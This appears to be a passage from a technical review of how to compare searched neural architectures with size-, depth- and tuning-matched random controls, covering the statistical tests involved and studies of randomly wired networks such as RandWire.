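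The conclusions we can draw from a shared training recipe depend on which network the recipe favours. If researchers tuned it on the searched network and the random controls still perform as well, that is strong evidence against the searched structure being better, because the tuning favoured the searched network. If the searched network performs better under that recipe, the tuning may be the reason.

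### What equal tuning costs

Equal tuning means trying as many training recipes for each random control as for the tested network. Trying every combination of five learning rates and three weight decay values on ten random networks takes 150 training runs instead of ten. Readers can check whether tuning was equal only if papers report it, and Yang and colleagues found no reported tuning time for any of the eight search methods they studied.

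*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a public platform for testing language-model architectures, offers three levels of tuning. At the first, researchers train the new architecture once at each of five compute budgets, using the baseline's settings, for a total of five runs. At the second, they try four to six model sizes per budget, which takes 20 to 30 runs. At the third, they also try four learning rates and four batch sizes for each model size, which takes 320 to 480 runs, and ten random controls would need up to 4,800. The first level favours the baseline, so a new architecture that wins there has won at a disadvantage, while one that loses may only have needed a different learning rate.

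Some compromises take less compute. Radosavovic and colleagues gave each random network a random learning rate and weight decay, then chose the values that worked best across the whole set. This recipe suits the random networks, so if a tested network still beats them, the result is stronger evidence for its architecture. The rule from Chen and colleagues takes even less compute because it needs only one sweep, on a small network.

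### Language models with depth, size and tuning matched

At the scale of language models, even a few tuned random controls would be very expensive. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, puts the cost of one training run for an 8-billion-parameter model at about $100,000, so ten controls at two learning rates each would cost about $2 million. Recent studies compare a few hand-designed networks instead.

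Depth matters here even at equal size. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares a 36-layer model with a wider 9-layer one. Both have 1.01 billion parameters and need the same computation. The deeper model was consistently better, but it needs about twice as much memory for its layers' outputs.

Deeper transformers can perform worse than shallow ones when training is short. Veldanda (2026), in *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict*, re-examined a claim that a tiny language model with three parallel pathways beats a transformer of the same size, about 60,000 parameters. Veldanda trained five transformers within 3% of that size, from one wide layer to six narrow ones. After 16 million bytes of text, the six-layer transformer's loss was 22.6% higher than the one-layer transformer's. The three-pathway model beat the six-layer transformer by 19.2% but the one-layer transformer by only 0.95%,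 which is within the noise. After 130 million bytes, a three-layer transformer was better than the one-layer one, and the three-pathway model beat every transformer tested by at least 22%. All the transformers shared one learning rate, and the short runs had only 245 training steps, so the deep ones may have done badly at first because they learn more slowly, as did the deep cells that Shu and colleagues studied.

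Some designs can't match a baseline in both depth and parameter count. A looped model passes its input through the same layers several times, which adds depth without adding weights. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) therefore includes separate comparisons at equal depth and at equal parameter count. A learning-rate sweep for each architecture found the same best rate, so both could fairly use it.

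Allen-Zhu matched the most properties at once, in 64 training runs with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Part of the study compares two models that keep a fixed-size memory of the text so far. GLA5 lets old content fade and adds new content, and GDN2 also corrects what it has already stored. Both had the same depth, width, memory size and division of parameters, saw the same data in the same order, and got two or three learning rates each. Allen-Zhu then added Canon layers, which mix each token (a word or piece of a word) with the three before it and add less than 0.2% to the parameters. The table gives average scores on 13 benchmarks:

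| Parameters | GLA5 | GDN2 | GLA5 with Canon | GDN2 with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 56.9 | 58.0 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| 3 billion | 63.0 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| 8 billion | 67.6 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.2 |

GDN2 leads at every size without Canon layers, but adding them removes its lead at the two smaller sizes. This suggests that much of the benefit of its more complicated memory came from mixing neighbouring tokens. The evidence is weaker at 8 billion parameters, where the lead only shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.2.

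Matching can also change the design under test. A third model, Mamba2, normally has twice as many layers as the others and lacks a component they have. Allen-Zhu halved its depth and added the component, so the results apply to this altered version.

The benefit of Canon layers in transformers held up better. In all four combinations of model size and training length, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them, and the average gain was between 0.8 and 1.5 points. The transformers with Canon layers also encoded word positions differently, so the gain reflects both changes together. Careful tuning made an even larger difference. On ten of the 13 benchmarks, Allen-Zhu's plain 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 2.5 points higher than one Nvidia trained on the same data with the same budget.

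## Statistics for comparing one network with a random set

Scores vary by chance even after researchers match size, depth and training recipe. The way to test whether a lead is more than luck depends on whether the claim is about a search method or a single network.

Researchers test whether a search method usually finds a better network than a random draw by running the search many times and comparing the results with many random networks. If the claim is instead that a single network, such as a published cell or a wiring diagram copied from a brain, has an unusually good structure, they compare its score with those of a null ensemble, a set of random networks that share chosen properties with it.

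The same experiment can give different answers to the two questions. When Yu and colleagues retrained the published DARTS cell on CIFAR-10, it scored 3.7 standard deviations above the random average, so it is probably better than most random cells. But that cell was the best of four searches, and the team's own DARTS searches gained only 0.18 points on average.

### Extra seeds are not extra architectures

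The score of architecture *i* in training run *j* has three parts:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + e_{ij}$$

Here *μ* is the average over all architectures, *a<sub>i</sub>* is how much better or worse architecture *i* is than that average, and *e<sub>ij</sub>* is the luck of the run. If researchers train *n* architectures *r* times each, the standard error of the overall average (its typical distance from the true one) is

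$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nr}}.$$

Extra runs of the same architectures shrink only the second term.

The seed test of Yang and colleagues gives rough estimates of both terms in the DARTS space. If the variation due to the seed is normally distributed with standard deviation *σ<sub>e</sub>*, two runs of one network differ by 2*σ<sub>e</sub>*/√π ≈ 1.13*σ<sub>e</sub>* on average. The average difference was 0.13 points, so *σ<sub>e</sub>* is about 0.115. Under the same assumption, the largest of the 32 differences should be about 0.38, and it was 0.39. The seed thus accounts for about a quarter of the total variance, and the rest corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.20 between architectures.

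With these values, the same number of training runs can give very different precision:

| Architectures | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 0.07 |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 0.03 |

Training one architecture eighty times measures its performance very precisely, but training eight architectures once each gives a better estimate of the average across the search space.

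Rankings give a second estimate of the seed's share of the variance. If architecture accounts for three quarters of the variance, scores under two seeds should have a correlation of 0.75. For normally distributed scores, that corresponds to a Kendall's tau of (2/π) arcsin 0.75 = 0.54. Yang and colleagues measured a tau of 0.48, which would put the seed's share at nearly a third. With only 32 networks, the two estimates are compatible.

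The random seed matters less in spaces where the networks differ more. Radosavovic and colleagues trained a top ResNet and a mid-ranked one 100 times each, and the gap between them was large compared with the variation between runs. Networks in that space vary in depth and width, whereas the DARTS space fixes the outer skeleton.

Yu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used one seed for all final training runs. This doesn't remove chance from the comparison, because the same seed gives different starting weights to networks with different layers. Radosavovic and colleagues found that even for one network, fixing the seed barely reduces the variation, since rounding in parallel arithmetic differs from run to run. Yu and colleagues defend their choice by citing evidence that starting weights change accuracy by less than 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points, but DARTS's lead over random sampling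 is smaller than that.

Confusing the sources of variation can make an interval far too narrow. *When Does Blockwise Additivity Break?* (2026) compares an evolutionary search with a deterministic method for choosing smaller versions of DeiT-B, an image-recognition network. At half the original budget, networks from three evolutionary searches reached accuracies of 74.10%, 75.16% and 74.43%, compared with 74.29% for the deterministic method. The paper reports an average lead of 0.27 points for evolution, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.48, even though one of the three searches produced a less accurate network than the deterministic method. Treating the three searches as the sample gives an interval of roughly −1.1 to 1.6, so a fourth search could easily do worse than the deterministic method. At a 40% budget, evolution leads by 3.41 points, and the interval from the three searches, about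 0.9 to 5.9, still excludes zero.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates the sources explicitly for two game-playing networks, one with memory and one without. It trains both with the same 30 seeds and tests them on the same maps. In its statistical model, the variance of a network's average score over *n<sub>s</sub>* seeds, *n<sub>m</sub>* maps and *n<sub>r</sub>* evaluations per map is

$$\frac{\sigma_{seed}^2}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma_{map}^2}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma_{seed \times map}^2}{n_s n_m} + \frac{\sigma_{noise}^2}{n_s n_m n_r}.$$

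The third term is there because some seeds do better on some maps than on others. Repeating the evaluations reduces only the last term. If researchers use the same maps for both networks, the maps' general difficulty cancels when they subtract the scores.

In image classification, the choice of test images also affects measured accuracy. An accuracy of 97% on 10,000 images has a sampling error of about 0.17 percentage points, but much of this error cancels in the comparison when the searched and random networks are tested on the same images.

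### Welch's t-test for repeated searches

To compare a set of searched networks with a set of random ones, Welch's t-test divides the difference between their averages by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1^2}{N_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{N_2}}}, \qquad \nu \approx \frac{\left(\dfrac{s_1^2}{N_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{N_2}\right)^2}{\dfrac{s_1^4}{N_1^2(N_1-1)} + \dfrac{s_2^4}{N_2^2(N_2-1)}}$$

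Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets, and *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of networks in them. The degrees of freedom, *ν*, reflect how precisely the standard deviations are estimated. With few networks, *ν* is small and *t* must be larger to reach the same p-value. Unlike Student's t-test, Welch's t-test doesn't assume that both sets are equally spread out. This suits architecture search, because a search may return nearly the same network every time while random draws vary.

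For DARTS on CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues report 96.62 ± 0.23 against 96.44 ± 0.19 and a p-value of 0.20. They describe ten runs per method, which gives

$$t = \frac{0.18}{\sqrt{0.0529/10 + 0.0361/10}} = 1.91, \qquad \nu = 17.4,$$

and a p-value of about 0.07. Rounding in the published averages is too small to explain the difference. Five runs per side would give *t* = 1.35 and a p-value of 0.22, much closer to the printed one. The printed value of 0.01 for ENAS also fits five runs, since ten would give about 0.0002. But NAO's CIFAR-10 value fits ten runs slightly better than five, and the Penn Treebank values fit eight to ten, so no single number of runs reproduces the whole table.

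With ten runs per side, the 95% confidence interval for DARTS's gain is −0.02 to 0.38 points. The upper end would be a large gain in this space, where the best of 214 random networks was only 0.53 points above the average. The experiment therefore does not show whether DARTS is useless or quite good here. A p-value of 0.20 makes DARTS look more likely to be useless than the data justify.

Small samples can also easily suggest a difference where none exists. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two sets of five runs of the same program, an algorithm that learns by trial and error. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031, which would usually be taken as evidence of a real difference.

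### How many networks a comparison needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If the true difference is *d* standard deviations, a test at the 0.05 level needs roughly

$$N \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

networks per side, plus about one more when the sets are small. The next table turns this around. It lists the smallest difference that a given number of networks detects with 80% power, if both sets have the 0.23-point standard deviation of random networks in the DARTS space.

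| Networks per side | Detectable difference (standard deviations) | In the DARTS space (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.09 |

Yang and colleagues used eight networks per side, so they could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or more. DARTS's gain of 0.31 points in their experiments was slightly smaller. If that was its true gain, a test of this size would miss it about three times in ten.

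These calculations require a standard deviation, which researchers can estimate from a pilot experiment. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests running a pilot of about ten seeds and deciding on the smallest improvement worth caring about. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, because small samples tend to underestimate the standard deviation. In their example, an unlucky pilot of five runs would lead researchers to plan 7 runs per side when they need 17.

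Other tests also need more runs. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) simulated several tests, and all needed close to 20 runs per algorithm to detect a difference of one standard deviation. The bootstrap, which estimates an interval by repeatedly resampling the observed scores, produced too many false positives with small samples, and they advise against using it with fewer than 50 runs. Tests based on ranks had false positive rates above 10% in some cases where the two sets of scores had distributions with different spreads or shapes.

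Pairing can help when two versions of a search share part of their randomness. Gandhi and colleagues ran 24 pairs of searches, starting both searches in each pair from the same partly trained weights. The version with extra weight updates found the better architecture in 19 pairs. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Randomly drawn networks don't naturally correspond to particular searched networks, so comparisons between the two groups usually have to be unpaired.

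Publishing the seeds makes a lucky choice easier to spot. Lindauer and Hutter recommend a simple sequence, such as 1 to 10. Yu and colleagues reproduced the published Penn Treebank perplexity of 55.7 with 1267, the seed Liu and colleagues had released. Their own ten searches used seeds starting at 1268 and averaged 60.61. Some of that gap may come from shorter training, because the best random cell improved from 57.60 to 55.93 when they trained it for 4,000 epochs instead of 1,000.

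### One network in a null ensemble

When the claim is about a single network, there is only one score on its side, and the number of controls takes over the role of sample size. The z-score gives the network's distance from the ensemble's average:

$$z = \frac{s - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

Here *s* is the tested network's score, and *μ*₀ and *σ*₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the controls' scores. Averaging the tested network's score over more training runs makes *s* more precise but doesn't add controls. Each control should get the same number of runs as the tested network, because averaging also reduces the spread of the controls' scores.

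A permutation p-value uses only the ranking. If *n* is the number of controls and *k* is the number that score at least as high as the tested network, then

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+1}.$$

If the tested network is another draw from the ensemble, it is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking. So the chance that it ranks in the top *k* + 1 is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1).

With five controls, the p-value can't be lower than 1/6, or 0.17, however well the tested network does. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 controls. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* uses 200, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. A value that low means only that no control did as well as the tested network. The retrained DARTS cell beat all ten of Yu and colleagues' random networks, for a p-value of 1/11, or 0.09. A t-test that allows for the uncertainty in *μ*₀ and *σ*₀ gives about 0.006,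 but it relies on the random scores following a bell curve, and ten scores are too few to check that.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that using *k*/*n* instead, the observed share of controls that did at least as well, produces too many false positives. With 20 controls, *k*/*n* is at most 0.05 when the tested network finishes first or second out of 21. A network drawn at random in the same way as the controls does that 9.5% of the time, nearly double the intended 5%.

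*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains that the formula also assumes the controls differ from one another and from the tested network. If draws can repeat, Phipson and Smyth find that (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is slightly too high, which makes the test conservative. Repeats are unavoidable when few matched networks exist. The published DARTS cell, for instance, has only eleven other wirings that match its depth and width. Even if all eleven were trained, the p-value for the wiring could not fall below 1/12.

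The z-score and the p-value can lead to very different conclusions when the scores are skewed. In NASBench-101, the best of the 423,624 cells has a z-score of only (95.06 − 90.93)/5.84 = 0.71, which would be unremarkable on a bell curve. The z-score is this low because a long tail of very bad cells inflates the standard deviation.

A narrow ensemble causes the opposite problem, because dividing by a tiny *σ*₀ turns a trivial difference into a huge z-score. A lead of 0.2 points is 0.9 standard deviations if the controls have a standard deviation of 0.23 points, but 10 if they have one of 0.02. Dividing by a small standard deviation between seeds has the same effect. On one prediction task in *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, engineered networks beat one copied from a brain by 10.1 seed standard deviations, which was only 0.14 percentage points. Such a lead may well be real, but few users would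 care about it. Papers should report the raw difference next to the z-score, especially when they compare z-scores from ensembles with different spreads.

### The best of 100 against the best of 1,000

Comparing only the best network from each set can make one method look better when there is no difference between them. Radosavovic and colleagues showed this by drawing two sets of networks from the same ResNet space, 100 for a "baseline" and 1,000 for a "new method", and comparing the lowest error in each. They repeated this 5,000 times, and the set of 1,000 had the lower error in 90% of the trials, often by a large margin.

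The 90% figure isn't specific to ResNets. Each of the 1,100 networks is equally likely to be the best, so the set of 1,000 contains the best one with probability 1,000/1,100, or 91%. A team that tries ten times as many variants of its own method as of the baseline should therefore beat the baseline about as often, even if its method is no better.

Radosavovic and colleagues then compared the full sets using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every error level, it takes the share of networks below that level in each set and finds the largest gap between the two shares:

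$$D = \max_e |F_1(e) - F_2(e)|$$

*D* was 0.079, with a p-value of 0.60, so the test found no difference. However, the test is not very sensitive. With samples of 100 and 1,000 networks, *D* has to reach about 0.14 for a p-value of 0.05. The test could miss an improvement confined to the best few percent of networks, which are the ones a search method is meant to find.

The test also can't show which set is better. Two sets with the same average but different spreads can give a large *D*, which is why Colas and colleagues advise against using the test to compare the performance of algorithms. It is suited to questions about whole search spaces, such as whether two of them produce the same range of networks.

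Estimating a full distribution takes more networks than estimating an average. When Radosavovic and colleagues compared samples with their full set of 25,000 networks, *D* was about 0.1 for a sample of 100 and fell little beyond 1,000. They recommend between 100 and 1,000 networks per space. Training 500 networks on CIFAR-10 took about 250 GPU hours, compared with 192 for one standard ResNet on ImageNet.

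### Correcting for many comparisons

A study with many comparisons will probably contain false positives if each comparison has a 5% chance of producing one. Yang and colleagues tested eight methods on five datasets. If no method had an advantage on any dataset, 40 independent tests at the 0.05 level would produce two false positives on average, and the probability of at least one would be 87%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 40 tests, each p-value must be below 0.00125. This keeps the chance of even one false positive under 5%, but it sharply reduces power. With eight networks per side, the detectable difference rises from 1.5 standard deviations to about 2.5. In the DARTS space that is 0.58 points, more than the difference between the average random network and the best of 214.

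The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results that researchers declare significant:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *i*-th smallest with 0.05 × *i*/*m*.
3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its threshold, and accept that result and all those with smaller p-values.

Yu and colleagues' table has six p-values. As printed, only the p-value for NAO's gain on CIFAR-10 is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0083. ENAS's gain on CIFAR-10 and NAO's loss on Penn Treebank are also significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, because their p-values of 0.01 and 0.02 are below their thresholds of 0.017 and 0.025.

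Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the number of random controls that a permutation test needs. A team that tests 20 networks with Bonferroni needs a p-value of 0.0025 or lower for each, which takes at least 399 controls per network. The mistaken formula *k*/*n* is especially harmful here because it can give a p-value of exactly zero, which passes any threshold. In Phipson and Smyth's example, 30,000 genes are tested with 1,000 permutations each, and about 30 would get a p-value of zero even if no gene had any effect.

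A correction for multiple comparisons can't account for comparisons that a paper leaves out. Radosavovic and colleagues note that papers rarely report how many networks the developers tried. A reader who sees one p-value therefore can't tell whether it was the lowest of twenty.

### Showing that two sets are equal

A test with too little power can miss a real difference between a searched network and random ones, so a non-significant result doesn't show that the searched network is no better. In a second example from Colas and colleagues, comparing two different algorithms with five runs each gave a p-value of 0.1, and the test had a 51% chance of missing a difference of the size observed. With ten runs each, the p-value was 0.0037.

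To support a claim of equality, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at the 0.05 level, one against each end of the margin.

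For DARTS, with ten runs per side, the 90% interval for the difference is 0.02 to 0.34 points. The interval extends past the 0.2-point margin, so the data don't establish equivalence. The earlier t-test didn't establish a difference at the 0.05 level either, so the result is more accurately described as "inconclusive" than as "no better than random".

Showing equivalence usually takes more networks than researchers train. With eight networks per side and a standard deviation of 0.23, the confidence interval extends about 0.2 points in each direction, so a true difference of almost 0.2 points remains possible even if the observed means are identical. To show with 80% power that the difference is less than 0.1 points, researchers would need about 90 networks per side, even if the true difference were zero.

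*Is Newborn Wiring Special?* is one of the few papers that report an equivalence margin. It compares brain networks with artificial networks matched to five of them, and finds an average difference of −0.16 z-score units (95% interval −0.57 to 0.25). The smallest margin that would allow a claim of equivalence is 0.47. The paper therefore treats the result as reflecting its limited sample size rather than as evidence that the two kinds of network are equal.

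## Networks wired by random graph generators

A network drawn at random from a cell-based search space still follows many hand-written rules. In the NASNet space, for example, every cell takes input from the two cells before it, and each of its five nodes combines exactly two earlier outputs. In *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019) dropped these rules, took the wiring from three classical random graph models, and tested whether the resulting networks could compete with networks found by search.

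### Three ways to draw a random graph

- The Erdős-Rényi model, ER(*P*), connects each pair of nodes with probability *P*, independently of all other pairs.
- The Barabási-Albert model, BA(*M*), starts with *M* unconnected nodes and adds the others one at a time. Each new node connects to *M* existing ones and favours those that already have many connections, so a few nodes become hubs.
- The Watts-Strogatz model, WS(*K*, *P*), places the nodes in a ring and connects each to its *K* nearest neighbours, half on either side. It then moves one end of each edge to a random node with probability *P*. When *P* is low, most connections stay local and a few shortcuts link distant parts of the ring.

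Each model favours certain kinds of graph. With the 32 nodes that Xie and colleagues used, there are 496 possible edges. ER(0.2) has 99 of them on average, and any graph is possible in principle. BA(5) always has 5 × 27 = 135. WS(4, 0.75) always has 32 × 4/2 = 64. (The paper gives this count as *N* × *K*, which counts every edge twice.)

### From a graph to an image classifier

Xie and colleagues turn a graph into a network, which they call RandWire, as follows:

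1. Number the nodes and point every edge from the lower number to the higher one, so that there are no loops. The numbers follow a random order in ER graphs, the order of arrival in BA graphs and the ring in WS graphs.
2. At each node, add up the inputs, each multiplied by a positive weight that the network learns.
3. Apply the same operation at every node, by default a 3×3 separable convolution, and send copies of the result along all outgoing edges.
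4. Add an input node that feeds every node with no incoming edge, and an output node that averages every node with no outgoing edge.
5. Use this graph as one stage of the network. Join several stages in a row, each with its own random graph, half the image height and width of the stage before, and twice the channels.

This procedure nearly fixes the size because almost all the weights are in the nodes. A separable convolution with 78 channels has 9 × 78 + 78² = 6,786 weights, so a stage with 32 of them has about 217,000. Each edge adds one weight. A BA(5) graph has 71 more edges than a WS(4, 0.75) graph, which makes the stage only 0.03% larger. The nodes must add their inputs, because concatenating them would make the convolutions larger in nodes with more inputs.

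Multiply-adds varied by about 2% between wirings. Part of this variation probably comes from the nodes at the start of each stage, which take in fewer channels than the others and vary in number from graph to graph. A comparison of two generators is therefore size-matched by design, and no networks need to be discarded or rescaled.

Depth still varies. In WS(4, 0), which rewires no edges, each node feeds the next two, so the longest path passes through all 32 nodes. A BA(1) graph is a tree, and its longest path usually passes through only a few.

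### Accuracy on ImageNet

The RandWire figures below are averages over five networks from WS(4, 0.75). ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 are standard hand-designed networks.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Multiply-adds (billions) | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 73.1 | 0.60 | 4.9 |
| NASNet-A | 74.0 | 0.56 | 5.3 |
| RandWire, small | 74.7 ± 0.25 | 0.58 | 5.6 |
| AmoebaNet-C | 75.7 | 0.57 | 6.4 |
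| ResNet-50 | 77.1 | 4.1 | 25.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 78.4 | 4.2 | 25.0 |
| RandWire, larger | 79.0 ± 0.17 | 4.0 | 31.9 |

All five small networks beat DARTS and NASNet-A, with the worst reaching 74.4%. This weakens any claim that DARTS and NASNet-A needed their searched wiring to reach their accuracy. It doesn't test the search methods themselves, because RandWire networks come from a different space with different operations. Isolating the effect of the DARTS cell's wiring requires keeping the cell's operations and redrawing only its connections, as Shu and colleagues did.

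The lead of 1.9 points over ResNet-50 is harder to interpret because the random networks have 25% more parameters, although the multiply-adds match. They were also trained with extra regularisation, including the random removal of an edge in some training steps. The lead over ResNeXt-50 is only 0.6 points.

The largest searched networks remained ahead of the randomly wired ones by 0.7 to 1.3 points. They used about 50% more multiply-adds and trained for more than 250 epochs instead of 100.

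### Small differences within a generator, large ones between generators

The accuracy of five networks from the same generator typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for repeated training of a single ResNet-50. If we take 0.3 and 0.15 as typical and subtract the variances, differences in wiring account for a standard deviation of about √(0.3² − 0.15²) = 0.26 points. Picking the best of several graphs from one generator would therefore gain little, and Xie and colleagues report averages instead.

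The gaps between generators were much larger. After 100 epochs, WS(4, 0.75) averaged 73.8% and BA(1) averaged 70.7%, a difference of about ten standard deviations. Some of this may be due to depth, since BA(1) networks are very shallow. But depth can't explain all the results, because WS graphs with no rewiring, which have the longest possible paths, did worse than rewired ones for every *K*.

All three models had settings that averaged above 73% accuracy, so a bad setting lowered accuracy more than the choice of model did. The pattern also held when Xie and colleagues replaced the operation in every node. For any two operations, accuracies were correlated across generators at 0.91 or higher.

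Performance thus seems to depend heavily on the statistics of the wiring and little on individual connections. Xie and colleagues set those statistics by choosing generator settings through trial and error, and they stress that their networks are not "prior free". They appear to have used the same ImageNet validation images to choose the settings and to compute the final scores, which may slightly inflate the winning setting's score. An average of five networks has a standard error of about 0.13 points, so the inflation is probably a few tenths of a point at most.

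Xie and colleagues also removed single nodes or edges from trained networks and measured accuracy without retraining. In WS networks, removing a node reduced accuracy more if the node fed many others. Removing an edge generally reduced accuracy more if its target had few other inputs, and ER networks were the least sensitive to edge removal. These tests show which parts a trained network relies on, but not whether the wiring was necessary, because a network trained without the missing part might have done just as well.

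### Which graph properties predict accuracy

*Analyzing Neural Networks Based on Random Graphs* examined the wiring statistics directly, using 1,020 networks with equal parameter counts trained on CIFAR-10. Besides graphs from the three classical models, it included graphs from brain scans and from a new generator that controls how far connections reach.

None of 54 graph properties was enough on its own to identify the best networks, and depth did not predict accuracy either. The worst networks were easier to recognise because they tended to be sparse, with long chains of operations. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, did better by combining the properties. It explained about 75% of the variance among 60-node networks it had not seen. This figure is for averages over five graphs from the same generator setting, so it doesn't show that the model ranks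 individual graphs that well.

The study then defined a "quasi-1-dimensional" graph as one that looks elongated when a standard algorithm draws it and that has no bottleneck (a single edge whose removal would split the graph in two). Of the 50 best networks, 68% had this property, compared with 17% of the other 970 and none of the worst 50. These shares imply that about 199 graphs had the property and that 34 of them, about one in six, reached the top 50, compared with about one in fifty of the remaining graphs. The property improves the odds considerably, but most graphs that have it are not among the best. The cut-off for "elongated" was estimated by eye from the same data, so the result needs confirmation on new networks.

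Some of this study's findings seem to contradict those of Xie and colleagues, whose best networks came from WS graphs. In this study, WS graphs made up 70% of the worst 50. The choice of settings probably explains much of the difference, because this study includes very sparse WS graphs in which each node starts with only two neighbours.

The study also found that mostly short-range connections worked best, whereas Xie and colleagues found that rewiring, which adds long-range connections, helped. A likely reason is that every node in the 1,020 networks has a built-in skip connection. Long-range edges help training signals reach early layers, and the built-in skips may already do this. The best wiring therefore depends on what each node does.

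The ranking of generators carried over fairly well to a second dataset. Across generator settings, average accuracies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had a correlation of 0.868, based on 450 of the networks.

### Relational graphs

You, Leskovec and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure of Neural Networks*, randomised the connections inside each layer. They divided a layer's units into groups and let an undirected graph determine which groups exchange information:

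$$x_i^{(r+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in N(i)} W_{ij}^{(r)} x_j^{(r)}\right)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* holds the values of group *i* at layer *r*, *N*(*i*) contains the group itself and its neighbours in the graph, *W<sub>ij</sub>* holds the weights between two groups, and *σ* is a simple nonlinear function. If every group connects to every other, the formula describes an ordinary fully connected layer.

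The team compared 3,942 graphs with 64 nodes, using a small five-layer network on CIFAR-10 and five seeds per graph. They adjusted each network's width to keep its multiply-adds within 0.5% of the fully connected version's. They described each graph by its average path length (the mean number of steps between two nodes) and its clustering (how often a node's neighbours are connected to each other).

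Error was lowest at intermediate values of both. It was 33.34% for the fully connected network and 32.05% for the best graph. That graph was the best of 3,942, so its result is probably partly luck. A fairer figure is the 32.50% listed for the region of graphs that did well across several types of network, which is still 0.84 points lower than the fully connected network's error. On ImageNet, the best graphs lowered the error of larger networks by 0.5 to 1.2 points.

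However, matching the computation this way changes the width. Between hidden layers, a graph with a quarter of the possible connections allows twice as many units for the same number of multiply-adds, so the gain over fully connected networks may come partly from wider layers. Comparing graphs with equal numbers of edges would avoid this, because their networks would have the same width. You et al. instead held either clustering or path length within a narrow range while varying the other, which doesn't fix the number of edges.

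### Searching for a better generator

If networks from one generator are nearly interchangeable, it makes sense to search over generators. Ru, Esperança and Carlucci (2020), in *Neural Architecture Generator Optimization*, did this with a hierarchical generator, in which each node of a random graph is itself a random graph of smaller graphs. They compared it with the generator from Xie and colleagues, training eight networks in each condition with at most 4 million parameters:

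| Generator | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, recommended settings | 94.1 ± 0.16 | 71.7 ± 0.36 |
| Xie and colleagues, tuned settings | 94.3 ± 0.13 | 73.0 ± 0.50 |
| Hierarchical, random settings | 95.7 ± 0.68 | 77.1 ± 1.34 |
| Hierarchical, tuned settings | 96.6 ± 0.15 | 79.3 ± 0.31 |

On CIFAR-10, the tuned hierarchical generator leads the recommended generator by 2.5 points. With random settings, the hierarchical generator leads by 1.6 points, so most of the gain comes from the human decision to nest the graphs, and the search adds 0.9. On ImageNet, two networks from a tuned hierarchical generator averaged 76.8%, compared with 74.7% for RandWire at almost the same parameter count. The networks were not matched for depth in any of these comparisons.

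A search for better wirings within the RandWire space gained less. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GraphPNAS*, trained a generator to produce good 32-node graphs and gave random search about the same compute. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, four networks from the learned generator averaged 62.57 ± 0.40%, and four from the best WS setting averaged 62.16 ± 0.92%. The difference is far from significant (Welch's *t* ≈ 0.8).

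The best learned network beat the best WS network by 0.68 points at nearly equal size, a difference well outside the variation across each network's three training runs. But this compares only two architectures. A graph with every possible connection reached just 60.82%, despite having slightly more parameters than either network.

### Later tests on easier tasks

Hershey, Paffenroth and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Relationship between Recurrent and Non-Recurrent Neural Networks*, discarded layers. They divided the weights of a four-layer network into blocks and scattered the blocks at random, which allows loops, while keeping the number of trainable weights the same. On distorted images of handwritten digits, the layered and scattered networks both reached about 92.7% accuracy. The networks are matched in parameters but not in effective computation, because although both apply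 their weights four times, only the scattered one can feed results back through the same weights. The task is also easy enough that many designs may do equally well.

Researchers still use random graph wiring. *CogniSNN* (2025) applies it to spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. In *Application of discrete Ricci curvature in pruning randomly wired neural networks*, Elumalai, Vijayaraghavan and colleagues (2025) trained ten networks from each classical random graph model to detect COVID-19 in chest x-rays. Their BA networks had 7% more parameters and 5% more multiply-adds than their WS networks, so randomly wired networks are not always matched in size to within 2%.

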